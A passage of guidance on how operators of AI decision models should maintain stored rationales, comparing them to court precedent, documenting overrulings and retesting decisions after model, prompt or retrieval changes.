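Some stored rationale will eventually turn out to be wrong. The model shouldn't discard it in the middle of a case, because a model that can drop any inconvenient reason isn't bound by its reasons. It can follow the rationale, distinguish the current case from the earlier one, or flag the rationale for review. A named person or group at the operator should have the power to overrule it, and customers should have some way to request that.

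Courts differ in how hard they make it to overrule a precedent. Britain's House of Lords did not accept that it could overrule its own decisions until 1966. The US Supreme Court can overrule its own, but often says it needs a "special justification" beyond the precedent being wrong. Schietzelt (2023), in *Wrong Enough to Fix*, criticizes the Court for applying its doctrine inconsistently and for not clearly defining what makes a precedent wrong.

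In Sigstad and Spamann's model, a judge overrules when

$$\alpha > C \times W^*,$$

where $\alpha$ is the value to the judge of the preferred result, $C$ is the cost of discarding one precedent, and $W^*$ is the smallest number of precedents that stand in the way. As decisions accumulate, $W^*$ can rise but not fall, so an early mistake becomes steadily harder to correct. An operator should review its first rulings early for this reason.

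A special justification seems too much to ask of most operators. Peters's weighing of benefits and burdens is a better guide, because it separates harmless errors from serious ones. If a shop's rationale is slightly too strict, the shop can change it next month and let anyone who relied on the old rule keep its benefit. If a hospital's model is sending patients home for a bad reason, the hospital should withdraw that reason the same day, even if many past decisions relied on it.

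The record of a change should let someone who wasn't involved reconstruct it. Suppose the shop decides that lateness should no longer defeat a claim when the fault was hidden. The record would include the old ruling and its reason, the new rule, who approved it and when, why the old rule was wrong, and which requests the new rule covers. It should also list later rulings that depended on the old one. Sigstad and Spamann point out that these remain in force, and may still block the new result, unless someone removes them too. The shop should keep the retired ruling in its archive but stop showing it to the model, which might otherwise copy its outcome.

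### What to retest after a model update

In 1991 the US Supreme Court overruled a four-year-old precedent that had restricted what juries could hear about a murder victim when deciding on a death sentence. According to *Mostly Settled, but Right for Now*, the difference was that two justices from the original majority had retired. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote in dissent that "Power, not reason, is the new currency" of the Court's decisions. A model update can have the same effect without anyone intending it or objecting on the record. The facts and the shop's policy stay the same, but a different model applies the policy.

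The operator should therefore treat an old rationale as untested until the new version has decided a sample of the same cases. It also needs to know how often two runs of the old version differ. Suppose they differ on 4% of 500 requests, and the new version differs from the old on 9%. If both versions are about equally random, about 5 percentage points of that difference, or 25 requests, reflect a real change. Someone should read all 45 requests on which the versions differ, because the changes may be concentrated in one kind of customer.

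The new version may reach the same results for other reasons, so agreement on outcomes isn't enough. The operator should repeat the factorial tests for factors that the rationales leave out, and check again whether the model responds to the reason in a stored ruling or just to the outcome. The operator must also test again what the model does by default. If, without seeing any ruling, the old version kept polite posts that named a private individual and the new version removes them, those posts no longer show whether the ruling has an effect.

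A new system prompt, a rewritten policy or a different method of retrieving past cases can also change decisions, so each calls for at least a smaller version of the same tests. The operator should save the results of repeated runs of the old version before switching, because the developer may withdraw it and make the comparison impossible.
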